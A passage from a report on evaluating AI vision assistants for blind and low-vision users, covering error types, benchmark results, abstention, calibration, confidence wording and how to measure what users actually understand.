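| Identifying toiletries and personal care products | 58 (67%) |
| Identifying an unknown item at home | 55 (64%) |
| Reading a medication label | 39 (45%) |
| Checking for allergens | 32 (37%) |
| Comparing two products | 27 (31%) |
| Checking an expiration date | 23 (27%) |

Respondents relied on AI less when a mistake could do more harm, but not consistently. More than half preferred human help when safety mattered most, yet 39 would usually use only AI to read a medication label. Privacy is one likely reason, since 48 said they would mostly use only AI when privacy mattered most.

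They also rated how often they met five kinds of error, from 1 ("never") to 6 ("very frequently").

| Kind of error | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Accurate, but missing critical information | 3.82 |
| Only partly correct | 3.32 |
| Not accurate | 3.24 |
| Extra details that are incorrect | 3.01 |
| Completely made up | 2.66 |

Missing information may rank first partly because it is the easiest problem to notice. One respondent wanted the color of a lipstick and heard everything on the label except the color. Another heard only "beans" and didn't know which kind. Both knew that a detail was missing, but they might not have noticed a wrong color or the wrong kind of beans, especially since more than half of the respondents said they checked product captions with a sighted person "rarely" or less often.

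Taking the photograph was often the hardest part. Of the respondents, 54 usually needed two or three photographs to get the information. When a tool reported that a picture was not good enough, they were on average between "slightly" and "somewhat" confident that they knew why.

### Five kinds of error

The survey's categories are close to the ones an evaluator needs, although two of them overlap. "Only partly correct" covers captions with a false detail, which the user may act on, and can also cover captions that are true but incomplete. The table separates five kinds of error, using a can of Great Value light red kidney beans as the example. The first two captions shorten what Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.2 produced for a blurred photograph of such a can, and the others are made up.

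| Kind of error | Caption | Effect on the user |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | "Dole sliced strawberries in syrup" | Believes the can contains fruit |
| Partly right | "Great Value tomato soup" | Has the right brand but the wrong food |
| Invented detail | "Great Value light red kidney beans, no added salt" | May rely on a claim that is not on the label |
| Omission | "Great Value kidney beans" | Doesn't know which variety it is |
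| Too vague | "A can of food" | Learns almost nothing new |

What counts as an error depends on what the user wanted to know. "Great Value kidney beans" is a complete answer for someone looking for any kidney beans, but not for someone whose recipe needs the light red kind. Before looking at any output, the evaluator therefore has to decide which details an answer must include, preferably after asking users.

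Absurd errors are often the least harmful because users can recognize them. Respondents told Garg and colleagues that apps had mistaken green beans for spark plugs and a pregnancy test for a pen. Someone holding a can of green beans is unlikely to believe it contains spark plugs. Other apps had mistaken garlic powder for turmeric, frozen shrimp for frozen chicken, and agave nectar for maple syrup. These errors are harder to notice because the app names the right type of product, so the package feels as expected and is in the expected cupboard.

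One respondent's app identified canned pears as canned peaches. Her husband was very allergic to peaches, and she said that getting the wrong product would probably have meant "a Benadryl shot for him". Canned pears and peaches can feel the same in the hand, like the Coca-Cola and Diet Coke in Hong and Kacorri's test. The family would have checked the can if the app had identified it as something implausible, such as spark plugs. This error alone would only have kept him from eating safe fruit. The reverse error, peaches identified as pears, could have put him in danger, and an app that confuses the two may well make both mistakes.

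A scoring rule that gives credit for close answers ranks the peaches higher, even though that answer is more dangerous for a blind person with an allergy in the family.

### One caption, two rules

Garg and colleagues labeled each test photograph with its product, brand and variety. One photograph shows a 12-pack of Sprite Zero with the word "Sprite" outside the frame. GPT-4.1 described it as a "twelve-pack of Dr Pepper Zero soda". A lenient scoring rule could give one point for each correct label, while a strict rule requires all three.

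| Label | Correct answer | Caption | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Soda | Soda | 1 | |
| Brand | Sprite | Dr Pepper | 0 | |
| Variety | Zero, 12-pack | Zero, 12-pack | 1 | |
| **Score** | | | **2 of 3 (67%)** | **0** |

The strict rule suits this caption better, because a person who wanted Sprite would open the wrong drink. But it also gives zero to the caption "a 12-pack of zero-sugar soda," which leaves out the brand. That caption is true, and the user can tell that something is missing.

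This can lead to the wrong choice between two systems. Suppose System A leaves out the brand in 20 of 100 captions and System B gives a wrong brand in 10. All other labels are correct. The lenient rule gives A 93% and B 97%, and the strict rule gives them 80% and 90%. Both rules rank B higher, although A's captions contain no false information. If a false brand is 10 times as harmful as a missing one, the total harm is 20 for A and 100 for B.

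It is therefore better to record whether each label is right, wrong, missing or too general, and to count invented details separately. The evaluator can then compute either score, or weight the errors differently for medicine and shampoo. The evaluator can also use the records to choose which errors to plant in a study of what users notice.

### The product photograph test

Garg and colleagues began with 23,431 VizWiz pictures. They kept the 14,398 in which workers had found text and which at least three of five workers had been able to caption. From these they formed a clear group, in which at least four workers had found no flaws, and a flawed group, in which at least four had marked the same kind of flaw or several kinds. Four researchers then reviewed both groups by hand and kept only pictures of a single packaged product, leaving 729 clear pictures and 1,696 flawed ones.

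Next, they labeled the product, brand and variety in each picture, searching online for the packaging when necessary. A second researcher checked each label. They dropped a picture if they were still unsure what it showed or could not agree on the label. This left all 729 clear pictures and 1,130 of the flawed ones, 1,859 in total.

Four models captioned every picture using the same prompt, which asked for the product type, brand and variety. The researchers graded all 7,436 captions by hand without knowing which model had written them. They accepted small spelling mistakes and synonyms such as "soft drink" for "soda", but marked a caption wrong if it missed a required detail or changed the meaning, for example by calling fried chicken grilled. On a trial set of 200 captions, the graders' agreement was 0.859 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

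| Pictures | Number | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| All flawed | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |
| One flaw | 460 | 82.8% | 78.7% | 55.7% | 48.3% |
| Several flaws | 670 | 69.4% | 66.9% | 36.1% | 27.8% |
| Blur, framing and rotation | 132 | 63.6% | 65.2% | 27.3% | 15.9% |

Testing only on clear pictures hides most of the difference between the models. GPT-4.1 beats Molmo by 12 percentage points on clear pictures and by 39 on flawed ones. Molmo is very slightly ahead of Llama on clear pictures but 8 points behind on flawed ones. A developer who used only clear pictures to choose between Molmo and Llama would probably pick Molmo, which works less well for blind users.

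GPT-4.1's accuracy over all 1,859 pictures is 84%, but this number has little meaning because it depends on how many pictures of each kind the researchers chose to include. The results for each kind are more useful, and a developer can weight them by how often the app's users send each kind.

Small differences between pictures can change whether a model identifies a product. All four models failed to identify a blurred, sideways box of Mucinex, a cough medicine, when half of the "M" was outside the frame. Three of the four identified it in a second picture, which was also blurred and sideways but showed the whole "M". On a bag of Tide Pods, GPT-4.1 and Gemini filled in the name from "Tid" and "DS". On the Sprite Zero, where the name was missing entirely, all four models named another brand.

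The 75% probably still overstates how often a blind user gets the right answer from a flawed photograph. The researchers removed a third of the flawed product pictures because they could not settle on a label, and these were presumably among the hardest. If GPT-4.1 had failed on all 566, its accuracy on flawed pictures would have been 50%. Pictures that most workers could not caption had already been removed. However, users often take several photographs, which raises their chance of eventually getting a correct answer.

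The published accuracy also counts omissions and false details alike, so it doesn't show how many of GPT-4.1's 284 failures would have misled anyone. The test leaves out expiration dates and ingredient lists, which BLV users want to know, because the researchers could not label them reliably from the pictures.

### Questions that do not match the scene

A blind person may often ask about something that is not in the scene, which a person who can see the scene rarely does, and the reply can confirm a mistaken belief. Two recent tests include such questions, but neither measures how common they are.

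VIABench, by Liu and colleagues, contains 761 videos. The researchers took the videos recorded by visually impaired people from YouTube, Bilibili and Douyin, keeping those that met their quality standards. They based the tasks on events in such videos and on users' comments. The warning task described earlier covers 21 kinds of event, including a blocked camera. In the second task, the model answers a question using only what the camera has shown so far. In the third, it guides the user through an action step by step. Suitable videos for the third task were scarce, so sighted annotators acted out 231 videos.

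| Model | Warnings | Questions | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.9 | 62.9 | 51.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.3 | 58.8 | 43.5 |
| GPT-4o | 19.2 | 56.6 | 43.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 18.5 | 39.5 | 20.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 11.8 | 38.9 | 27.1 |

Scores are out of 100. GPT-5 graded the answers, including its own, which may have raised its score. For the warnings, the first three models received one frame at a time because of limits on outside researchers' access, so their scores may understate how well they could do with continuous video.

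In one video, a person climbing a fixed staircase asks why the escalator isn't moving and whether there is a power outage. InternVL3.5-8B replied that the cause might be a malfunction or maintenance, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B replied that the escalator might be temporarily out of service. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro explained that the person was on a staircase with escalators on either side. The errors in the first two replies are hard to catch because they fit what the user already believes. Those replies also share many words with a correct answer about escalators, so Liu and colleagues told the grading model to check the safety-critical facts instead of general similarity.

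In another video, the user asks how much time is left on a washing machine, but the display is too far away to read. The correct reply is to tell the user to move the camera closer, and GPT-5 did so. InternVL3.5-8B replied that the display was visible on top of the machine, which doesn't help a blind user, but the user can tell that it doesn't. Gemini 2.5 Pro incorrectly answered that 25 minutes remained. Liu and colleagues credit Gemini with understanding that the user was blind, but its reply is the most likely of the three to become an undetected error.

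*Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2025) also began with a survey of 106 visually impaired people. Inaccurate answers stood out among the problems they described, and respondents often mentioned how hard these were to check. The researchers then tested 12 openly available models on five tasks, though not every model on every task.

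| Task | Source | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Captioning | VizWiz pictures, some re-captioned for cultural content | About a third of the captions checked from the two best models were correct but missed cultural details |
| Questions about pictures | VizWiz users' own questions, 500 of them translated into 34 languages | 40% to 76% accuracy in English, 17% to 45% in the other languages |
| Reading braille | Text rendered as pictures of braille | Only one of eight models could do it |
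| Naming objects in video | Videos by BLV people | 52% to 70% for everyday objects, 21% to 44% for assistive ones |
| Questions about video | 882 questions that the researchers wrote for 98 videos by BLV people | 56% to 78% on descriptions, 46% to 64% on positions, 8% to 18% on objects not in the video |

The last and most worrying result concerns questions about something not in the video. The correct answer was that the video did not contain the information, but the models nearly always gave a concrete answer. One replied "Amazon" when asked what a parcel said. LLaVA-Video did best on descriptive questions (78%) and worst on unanswerable ones (8%), so a test with only answerable questions would have favored it.

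The source of the questions affects how realistic they are. VizWiz users asked about their own pictures because they wanted the answers, and their mistakes about what the camera had captured are real. Researchers who can see a video can make up a question about a parcel that isn't there, but they may choose objects that a blind person would never ask about. The escalator question is more realistic because the user is on a flight of steps and knows that escalators are nearby.

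### What better models have fixed

The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier. GPT-4.1 had little room for improvement on clear pictures of American products, and the stronger models in VIABench corrected the mistake in the escalator question. Models may also do poorly on braille because they lack training in it. After Karamolegkou and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 on braille, its transcription score rose from 8.5 to about 85 out of 100.

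Better models can help more with some flaws in photographs than with others. Rotation destroys no information, and GPT-4.1 was right on 89% of the pictures whose only flaw was rotation, compared with 35% for Molmo. Software that turns the picture upright before the model processes it might close much of that gap. Bad framing removes information, so the model has to infer what is missing from what is visible. It may succeed when part of a name is visible, such as "Tid", but still have to guess when the whole name is missing.

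In *Telling Is Not Seeing*, Chen (2026) compared how well people and three models from late 2026 (Gemini-3.8-Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol) could tell which of 16 kinds of object a photograph showed at eight levels of blur. Blur lowered the accuracy of all three models about as much as it lowered people's. At one level, people were right 59% of the time and Gemini 61%, although Gemini was right 98% to 99% of the time on clear photographs. None of the 14 models Chen tested tolerated more blur than people did.

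The comparison probably makes the models look a little better than they are. The four human observers saw each photograph for a fifth of a second, while a sighted volunteer on a call can study a picture for a minute and zoom in. The photographs were also grayscale, artificially blurred and taken by sighted people, and telling a shoe from a car requires much less detail than reading a flavor name. Chen's results suggest that blur is still a problem for the newest models, but because of these differences they can't provide a current figure to replace the 75%.

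The researchers in Garg and colleagues' study could name every product in their 1,130 flawed pictures, although they had plenty of time and could search online. Most of the pictures that GPT-4.1 got wrong must therefore have contained enough information for a better model to identify the product. But for many of the 566 pictures the researchers dropped, the user would need to take another photograph, whichever model the app used.

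An evaluator can measure unreadable photographs and model errors separately by recording the ground truth from the object instead of the photograph. If BLV participants photograph products whose barcodes the evaluator has already scanned, the evaluator can keep even the pictures that nobody can identify. Sighted people then try to read each photograph without time pressure. The share they can't read is due to the photograph, and wrong answers on the rest are the model's errors.

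Finding out what a model was trained on helps to show whether its high score comes from reading the photograph. The two best models on Karamolegkou and colleagues' English questions, PaliGemma and MiniCPM-V-2.6, had both been trained on VizWiz questions, and their scores fell the most when the questions were in other languages. Testing on new photographs avoids this problem.

The other check is to run the test again with the pictures heavily blurred. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) did this on 12 standard tests with three small open models. Between 29% and 48% of the models' answers stayed the same at every level of blur, even when the outlines of objects could no longer be seen. Many of these answers were correct. A question that a model can answer from such a picture measures how well it guesses, so the evaluator should remove it or count it separately.

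## Testing whether the system declines or signals doubt when it should

When a photograph of a label is too blurred to read, telling a blind user so is usually more useful than guessing. Abstention means declining to answer, or telling the user that the image doesn't allow an answer. A system can also give its answer and add that it may be wrong. An evaluator has to test both behaviors and count unnecessary refusals and warnings, because a system could avoid misleading users by declining every question.

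### Calibration

A system is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. To measure this, the evaluator groups the answers by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers. The table gives invented results for 400 answers about product labels.

| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Correct answers | Difference |
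|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 100 | 60% | 55 (55%) | 5 points |
| 70–90% | 100 | 80% | 70 (70%) | 10 points |
| 90–100% | 200 | 97% | 180 (90%) | 7 points |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which is the average difference, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

(100 × 5 + 100 × 10 + 200 × 7) / 400 = 7.25 percentage points

A low calibration error does not prove that the confidence scores are useful. This app is right about 76% of the time. If it attached a confidence of 76% to every answer, its calibration error would be close to zero, but users couldn't tell which answers to doubt.

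The average can also hide a problem in the highest group, which matters most for medicines. Checking that group takes many answers. If an app makes no errors in 100 answers, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. Showing that the rate is below 2% would take about 150 answers without an error.

Many vision-language models don't give app developers a usable confidence score. The prototype in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* uses agreement instead, and can report how many of nine descriptions from three models support each detail. For the coffee table mentioned earlier, marble had 56% support, glass 33% and wood 11%. These figures are not probabilities of being right, since three of the five descriptions that mentioned marble came from a single model.

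An evaluator can test such percentages the same way as confidence, by checking whether details with 56% support are true about 56% of the time. If an app expresses doubt only in words, the evaluator can compare the error rates of statements with and without "appears to be".

### Coverage and the error rate among answers

Coverage is the share of questions the system answers. Requiring more confidence before the system answers lowers coverage. It also lowers the error rate among the answers given if more confident answers are more often correct. The table shows this for the same 400 answers.

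| App answers when confidence is | Coverage | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 100% | 305 | 95 | 24% |
| Above 70% | 75% | 250 | 50 | 17% |
| Above 90% | 50% | 180 | 20 | 10% |

Neither coverage nor the error rate means much alone. A developer could truthfully advertise a 10% error rate without mentioning that the app declined half of the questions. A second app with 80% coverage and a 12% error rate would be better than the first app at 75% coverage, because it answers more questions and gets a smaller share of its answers wrong.

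### When an app should answer

Let p be the probability that the answer is right, b the benefit of a right answer, and c the cost of a wrong answer that the user believes. Declining counts as zero. The expected value of answering is

p × b − (1 − p) × c

which is above zero when

p > c / (b + c)

The threshold for hazard warnings comes from the same kind of comparison.

Suppose a right answer about a tin of soup has a benefit of 1, and opening the wrong tin has a harm of 1. The app should then answer whenever its confidence is above 50%. For a medicine, if the benefit is still 1 and a wrong name has the earlier harm of 50, the threshold is again about 98%. The next table applies both sets of values to the 400 answers.

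| App answers when confidence is | Total value for soup | Total value for medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 305 − 95 = 210 | 305 − 4,750 = −4,445 |
| Above 70% | 250 − 50 = 200 | 250 − 2,500 = −2,250 |
| Above 90% | 180 − 20 = 160 | 180 − 1,000 = −820 |
| Never | 0 | 0 |

For soup, the app should answer every question. For medicine, it would do less harm by declining them all, because even its most confident group of answers is right only 90% of the time. The rule would not prevent this harm if the app used its raw confidence, because the app would still give any answers in that group with a confidence above 98%. If those answers were also right only 90% of the time, every 100 of them would bring 90 units of benefit and 500 units of harm.

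The rule assumes that the user believes every wrong answer. If the user notices a share d of the errors, and a noticed error does no harm, the expected harm from a wrong answer falls from c to (1 − d) × c. Noticing half of the errors, as participants did in Hong and Kacorri's grocery test, would lower the medicine threshold only from 98% to 25/26, or 96%. Noticing 90% would lower it to 5/6, or 83%.

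The harm an error does also depends on the person, and a tin of soup may need the same threshold as medicine if the user has a serious allergy. Preferences differ too. Of the six Twitter users MacLeod and colleagues observed, one would have accepted less information if it was reliable, while another wanted more information even if some of it was wrong, and preferred to decide what to trust.

### Questions that the photograph cannot answer

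Blind people's questions often have no clear answer in the picture. According to *BLaVe-CoT* (2025), crowdworkers found about 28% of the questions in VizWiz hard to answer. In *Lost in Contrast*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested nine models from families such as Qwen, LLaVA and Gemma on 512 VizWiz questions, 166 of which had the official label "unanswerable". They also asked the models to name the dish in 2,424 food photographs.

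These two tests differ in why a model should decline. In VizWiz, the information is missing from the photograph. In the food photographs, the dish is visible but a model may not recognize it, so the researchers determined separately for each model which dishes it should decline to name, selecting those for which the correct name was not the model's first choice and ten separate attempts all failed. A blind user benefits from a refusal in both cases, but another photograph is likely to help only in the first, while in the second the user needs a different app or a person.

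Plain accuracy gives no credit for declining, so it rewards guessing. Zhang and colleagues' main score, decision utility, gives credit for correct answers and justified refusals, and zero for wrong answers and unnecessary refusals. A program that declined all the VizWiz questions would score 166/512, or 32%.

For someone who can't check the output, a wrong answer is usually worse than an unnecessary refusal. An older score, effective reliability, suits that person better because it gives zero for any refusal and subtracts a penalty for a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues also report this score, using penalties of 1, 10 and 100. If a correct answer earns 1 point, these penalties correspond to confidence thresholds for answering of 50%, 91% and 99%.

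Their experiments also show that a technique for reducing hallucinations can nearly eliminate refusals. Visual contrastive decoding compares a model's word probabilities for the photograph with those for a distorted copy, then favors words that the original makes more likely. With this technique, the nine models declined in only three of 21,816 replies about the dishes.

Adding an instruction to decline when unsure did not fully solve the problem. The instruction usually makes "unknown" even more likely for the distorted copy than for the original, so subtracting the copy's scores cancels much of the instruction's effect. When the researchers gave the instruction only with the original photograph, one model declined about three quarters of the food questions, often unnecessarily.

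The proposed method adds the effect of the instruction once and keeps it separate from the comparison between the two pictures. On VizWiz, two versions of this method beat the best competing method for each model by an average of 7.41 and 8.35 percentage points of decision utility. The lost refusals had not lowered answer accuracy, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed them.

Models can often recognize an unanswerable question when asked to check, but they rarely mention the problem otherwise. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) tested 11 models on ordinary photographs that did not come from blind people. Half of the questions were unanswerable. The researchers asked each question directly, then asked the model whether the photograph contained enough information to answer it.

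| Models | Request | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight open models | Answer the question | 11.4% | 100% |
| Eight open models | Judge whether it is answerable | 78.0% | 77.2% |
| Three closed models | Answer the question | 16.3% | 98.0% |
| Three closed models | Judge whether it is answerable | 94.9% | 68.4% |

An app could therefore run this check before answering, but it would then decline many questions it could have answered. Suppose 280 of 1,000 questions are unanswerable, about the share of difficult questions in VizWiz. At the closed models' rates, the check would reduce the number of unanswerable questions the app answers from 234 to 14, but increase the number of answerable questions it declines from 14 to 228.

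The total number of bad decisions is almost the same with or without the check, so whether to use it depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The check makes sense for medicine labels but may not for shirt colors. The calculation is only illustrative, because He and Chen removed unanswerable questions that were easy to recognize from their wording. A manual review of 100 test questions also found that only 93% of the annotations were accurate.

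The models' internal activity contained more information about missing evidence than their replies showed. In one small model, a measure computed from that activity ranked an answerable question above an unanswerable one about 90% of the time. He and Chen then trained the model to decide explicitly whether to answer or decline before writing its reply, and the share of correct decisions rose from 57% to 86%.

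### How the wording of a request changes the answer

A blind person who asks "What name is on this badge?" may not know that the name is illegible, and the question implies that there is a name to read. In *Tone Matters*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how strongly such requests encourage a model to invent an answer. They generated 600 images, each with one important detail missing or illegible, such as the name on a badge or the time on a clock. They put five versions of each request to three small open models (MiniCPM-V 2.6, Qwen2-VL and Qwen3-VL).

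| Level | Request about a badge |
|---|---|
| 1 | Asks whether the name is clearly visible, yes or no |
| 2 | Asks the model to attempt a transcription |
| 3 | Tells the model to transcribe the name accurately |
| 4 | States that the model is required to transcribe it |
| 5 | Demands the name immediately and forbids refusal |

Human annotators counted a reply as a hallucination if it gave a specific name, time or other missing detail. For all three models, hallucinations rose sharply from level 1 to level 2. In one example, a model correctly answered "No" when asked whether the time on a watch was visible. When asked to transcribe the time, it replied that the watch seemed to read approximately 3:13, and it repeated 3:13 at every higher level.

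More forceful requests did not always produce more hallucinations. The rate fell between levels 2 and 3 for Qwen3-VL, between levels 3 and 4 for Qwen2-VL, and at level 5 for MiniCPM-V. Hong and colleagues suggest that forceful language can trigger refusals because developers trained the models to refuse hostile requests.

Some of these refusals would not help a user. At level 5, one model cited privacy when it declined to give the name on a badge. The reply counts as a success because it contains nothing made up, but it implies that the badge has a readable name, so the user might ask someone else to read it instead of moving the camera.

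The sharp rise after level 1 also partly reflects a change in the type of question, not just the change in tone. The level 1 prompt is a yes-or-no question about visibility, while the prompts at the other levels are requests for the text itself. A model that answered "No" to every level 1 question would have a perfect score there, because none of the 600 images contained the requested detail. The researchers would have needed a matching set of readable images to find out whether the models could also recognize legible badges.

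The comparison among levels 2 to 5 is cleaner, and the ordinary requests at levels 2 and 3 are closest to what a user would say. An evaluator should collect several phrasings from BLV people and test them all on the same photographs. Testing only "Can you read the name?" could make an app look safer than it is for people who ask "What's the name?"

### Building a fair test of refusals

The best way to stop a system from scoring well by always answering or always declining is to test it on pairs of questions, one answerable and one not. *Dr. No* (2026) uses an existing benchmark that does this and reports "dual accuracy", which gives credit only if the model answers the answerable question correctly and declines the other, so either strategy scores zero.

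*VB* (2026) makes small edits to an image to check whether the model changes its judgment when and only when the visible evidence changes. An evaluator could do the same with real packages by photographing a carton of milk twice, once with the expiration date in the frame and once with the date just outside it. Blur, brightness and background would stay the same, so the model could not use them to decide when to decline.

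Without such precautions, a test may contain clues to which questions are unanswerable. He and Chen trained a simple program to predict whether each question in the benchmark that *Dr. No* uses was marked answerable. It was right 90% of the time without the images. For table questions in another benchmark, whose makers created the unanswerable ones by blanking out cells, a program given only the image was right more than 99% of the time. A model could learn to decline in such a test by detecting the blank cells, and still invent an answer when a finger covers part of a real label.

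A lucky guess can also count as a correct answer. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that researchers sent 4,751 questions to five models without the images, and at least one model answered 2,190 of them (46%) correctly. The share was 61% for multiple-choice questions and 86% for yes-or-no questions, both somewhat lower than would be expected if all five models guessed at random. It was 17.5% for the other open-ended questions, so these are better for testing whether a model has read a label.

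The evaluator also has to decide how to score empty replies. In the same test, GPT-5.5 returned nothing for 79% of the questions without images and 38% of those with images. The researchers did not count an empty reply as declining. A speech app would have to replace it with a spoken message, because a blind user who hears nothing can't tell whether the photograph was unreadable or the app had failed.

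A useful refusal includes a reason. *VB* tests whether models can identify why the image doesn't settle the question, for example because something blocks the view. An evaluator testing an app could separately record whether the app declined, whether its reason was correct, and whether it told the user what to change. "I can't read the date" is honest, but "The date may be on the side facing away from the camera" gives the user something to do next, if it is true.

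### Putting the warning into words

An app can also answer and let the user judge how much to trust the answer. The news item *Review finds visual assistive tools lack safety prioritization and reliability cues* reports that the major commercial products do not provide a reliability cue for each output. The review, published in *Biomedical Engineering Letters*, proposes a framework that adapts to the user's task.

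In their online experiment with 100 blind and visually impaired people, MacLeod and colleagues tested how to phrase such cues. Participants read ten tweets with automatic captions, after a warning that the captions might be wrong. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four ways of expressing the captioning system's confidence. The table shows how each way would introduce a caption with 80% confidence.

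| | Numbers | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive wording | "There's an 80% chance…" | "I'm really confident…" |
| Negative wording | "There's a 20% chance I'm wrong, but…" | "There's a small chance I could be wrong, but…" |

Four captions fitted their tweets well, four did not fit, and two were in between. For the captions that did not fit, negative wording lowered trust from 2.0 to 1.8 on a three-point scale, and lowered ratings of how much they helped people understand the image from 3.8 to 3.4 out of 5. For the captions that fitted, the helpfulness rating rose from 3.8 to 4.0, and trust did not change significantly. Overall trust was also unchanged, and the researchers found no significant difference between numbers and words.

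The effects were small. A drop of 0.2 is equivalent to one person in five lowering their rating by one step. By the study's measure of effect size, wording accounted for about 3% of the variation in trust. The statistical test also appears to have treated each person's ratings of four captions as independent, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

The experiment did not test whether people trusted right captions and distrusted wrong ones. All four captions that didn't fit were at least partly wrong, but some that fitted were wrong too. One described two otters as a bear swimming, and another described pasta with pesto and basil as a plate of food with broccoli. Ideally, negative wording would have lowered trust in such captions, but trust held steady. The wording therefore seems to have made people more suspicious of captions that already looked odd, without helping them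 catch plausible errors.

No phrasing can make up for inaccurate confidence values. The captioning system described an image of an alligator on a golf course as "a horse standing on top of a lush green field" with 98% confidence. Participants who received negatively framed numbers heard that there was a 2% chance of error, and those who received negatively framed words heard, "There's no way I'm wrong about this."

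Participants also seem to have paid little attention to the confidence levels. Average trust was 2.0 for high-confidence captions and 1.96 for low-confidence ones. One of the Twitter users in the earlier observations called the confidence levels the least useful part of what he heard, because he already knew a computer had written the captions.

### Showing where descriptions disagree

An app can help users find contradictions in its output instead of stating a confidence level. Earlier prototypes, including ImageExplorer in 2022, let people explore the parts of an image separately, which could expose details that didn't fit together. If the app reported an accordion in a kitchen, for example, the user might suspect a recognition error.

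*Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* also tested whether hearing how models disagree helped the 15 people who had flagged few claims in single descriptions. Nine were totally blind and six had some light perception. They were asked to point out anything unreliable, including false statements, speculation and opinions.

Participants went through nine images, three in each of three conditions. In the first, they received one description per image. In the second, they received a list of nine descriptions per image, made by running GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro three times each. In the third, they received a combined description that included the differences, as in "marble or glass or wood", along with a summary of where the models agreed and disagreed.

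| | One description | Nine descriptions | Combined description and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Perceived reliability (out of 7) | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |
| False claims correctly flagged | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Speculative claims correctly flagged | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| Claims wrongly flagged | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Opinions flagged | 1 | 12 | 13 |

Participants flagged 4.9 times as many claims with the summary as with one description. Nine descriptions contain more claims than one, and therefore more errors to find, so this ratio doesn't measure how much better participants became at finding errors. The study does not report how many false claims participants could have flagged in each condition, so readers cannot calculate the share they caught.

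Participants correctly flagged six times as many false claims in the list as in the single descriptions. If the nine descriptions together contained six times as many different false claims as one description, participants caught the same share in both conditions. For the share to be the same with the summary, the nine descriptions would have to contain nine times as many. That seems unlikely because models often repeat their errors, but the published figures don't rule it out.

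Wrong flags also rose, from 5 with one description to 13 with the summary. Correct flags rose more, so wrong flags fell from 22% to 13% of all flags on false, speculative or correct claims. The summary therefore did more than make people flag everything. With the list, the share was 20%, almost the same as with one description.

When participants had several descriptions, they flagged claims almost always because the descriptions disagreed (97 of 101 flags with the list and 112 of 118 with the summary). But descriptions can differ without any being wrong. For a map with many numbers, different models picked out different ones, and a participant flagged a correct claim about Romania because only some models mentioned it.

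Agreement can mislead people too. One participant said the list of agreements made her feel "pretty secure". If all three models misread a blurred dose the same way, the summary would list the wrong dose among the agreements, where a user has the least reason to check.

The fall in perceived reliability, from 5.78 to 3.93, is hard to interpret for another reason. The researchers chose the nine images because they were likely to produce errors or disagreement, so lower trust may well have been justified. But participants rated whole descriptions rather than individual claims, so the ratings can't show whether trust fell only for the false claims or also for the true ones. The study also had no set of easy images on which trust should have stayed high.

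Eleven of the 15 participants ranked the summary first. The plain list was much less popular, since 13 said it contained too much information. Someone using a screen reader has to listen to the descriptions one after another and remember them. An evaluator of such a feature should therefore record the time per answer and compare it with the time needed to take another photograph or call someone.

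### Testing whether trust follows accuracy

A good warning lowers trust in wrong answers and leaves trust in right ones unchanged. The evaluator can test this with the planted errors described earlier, by showing warnings to only some participants. The evaluator again measures d, the share of wrong answers that users reject, and r, the share of right answers that they reject. If a warning raises both by the same amount, it has only made users more suspicious of all answers.

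The warnings should come from the system being tested. If the evaluator adds a warning to every wrong answer and to no right ones, the experiment measures whether people follow perfect warnings, which no real app can give. The table shows an invented example with realistic gaps.

| | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Share that come with a warning | 40% | 5% |
| Share rejected when there is a warning | 80% | 80% |
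| Share rejected when there is no warning | 20% | 2% |
| Share rejected overall | 44% | 6% |

Overall, users reject d = 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 44% of wrong answers. Without any warnings, d would have been 20% and r would have been 2%, so the warnings more than double d and raise r only slightly. Better phrasing could improve the result only slightly, because users already reject most answers that come with a warning. The developer would gain more from getting the system to warn about the other 60% of its errors.

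The calculation assumes that users treat answers without a warning as they did before, but they may take the missing warning as a sign that the answer is right. A participant in the study of disagreeing descriptions judged the description of a chart very reliable because it contained no phrases such as "perhaps", although the chart was among the images whose descriptions had the most factual errors. If users in the example rejected only 10% of the wrong answers that had no warning, d would be 38% instead of 44%. An evaluator should therefore report d separately for errors with and without a warning, and compare the second figure with results from people who used the app with its warnings switched off.

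## Measuring what users understand and can do

Satisfaction ratings are the easiest way to measure whether an app helps people, but like trust ratings, they don't reflect errors that users haven't noticed. They may therefore improve when an app's errors become harder to catch.

Suppose users rate an answer 5 out of 5 when it seems right and 2 when they notice an error. If e is the share of wrong answers and d is the chance that a user notices that a wrong answer is wrong, the average rating is 5 − 3 × e × d. The table applies this formula to two invented apps.

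| | App A | App B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 10% | 20% |
| Errors that users notice | 80% | 10% |
| Average rating | 4.76 | 4.94 |
| Undetected errors, as a share of all answers | 2% | 18% |

App B gets the higher rating although it leaves users with nine times as many undetected errors. Ratings are still useful for judging whether an app is pleasant and quick to use. To learn whether it informs people correctly, the evaluator also has to record what each person believed or did after using it and compare that with the ground truth.

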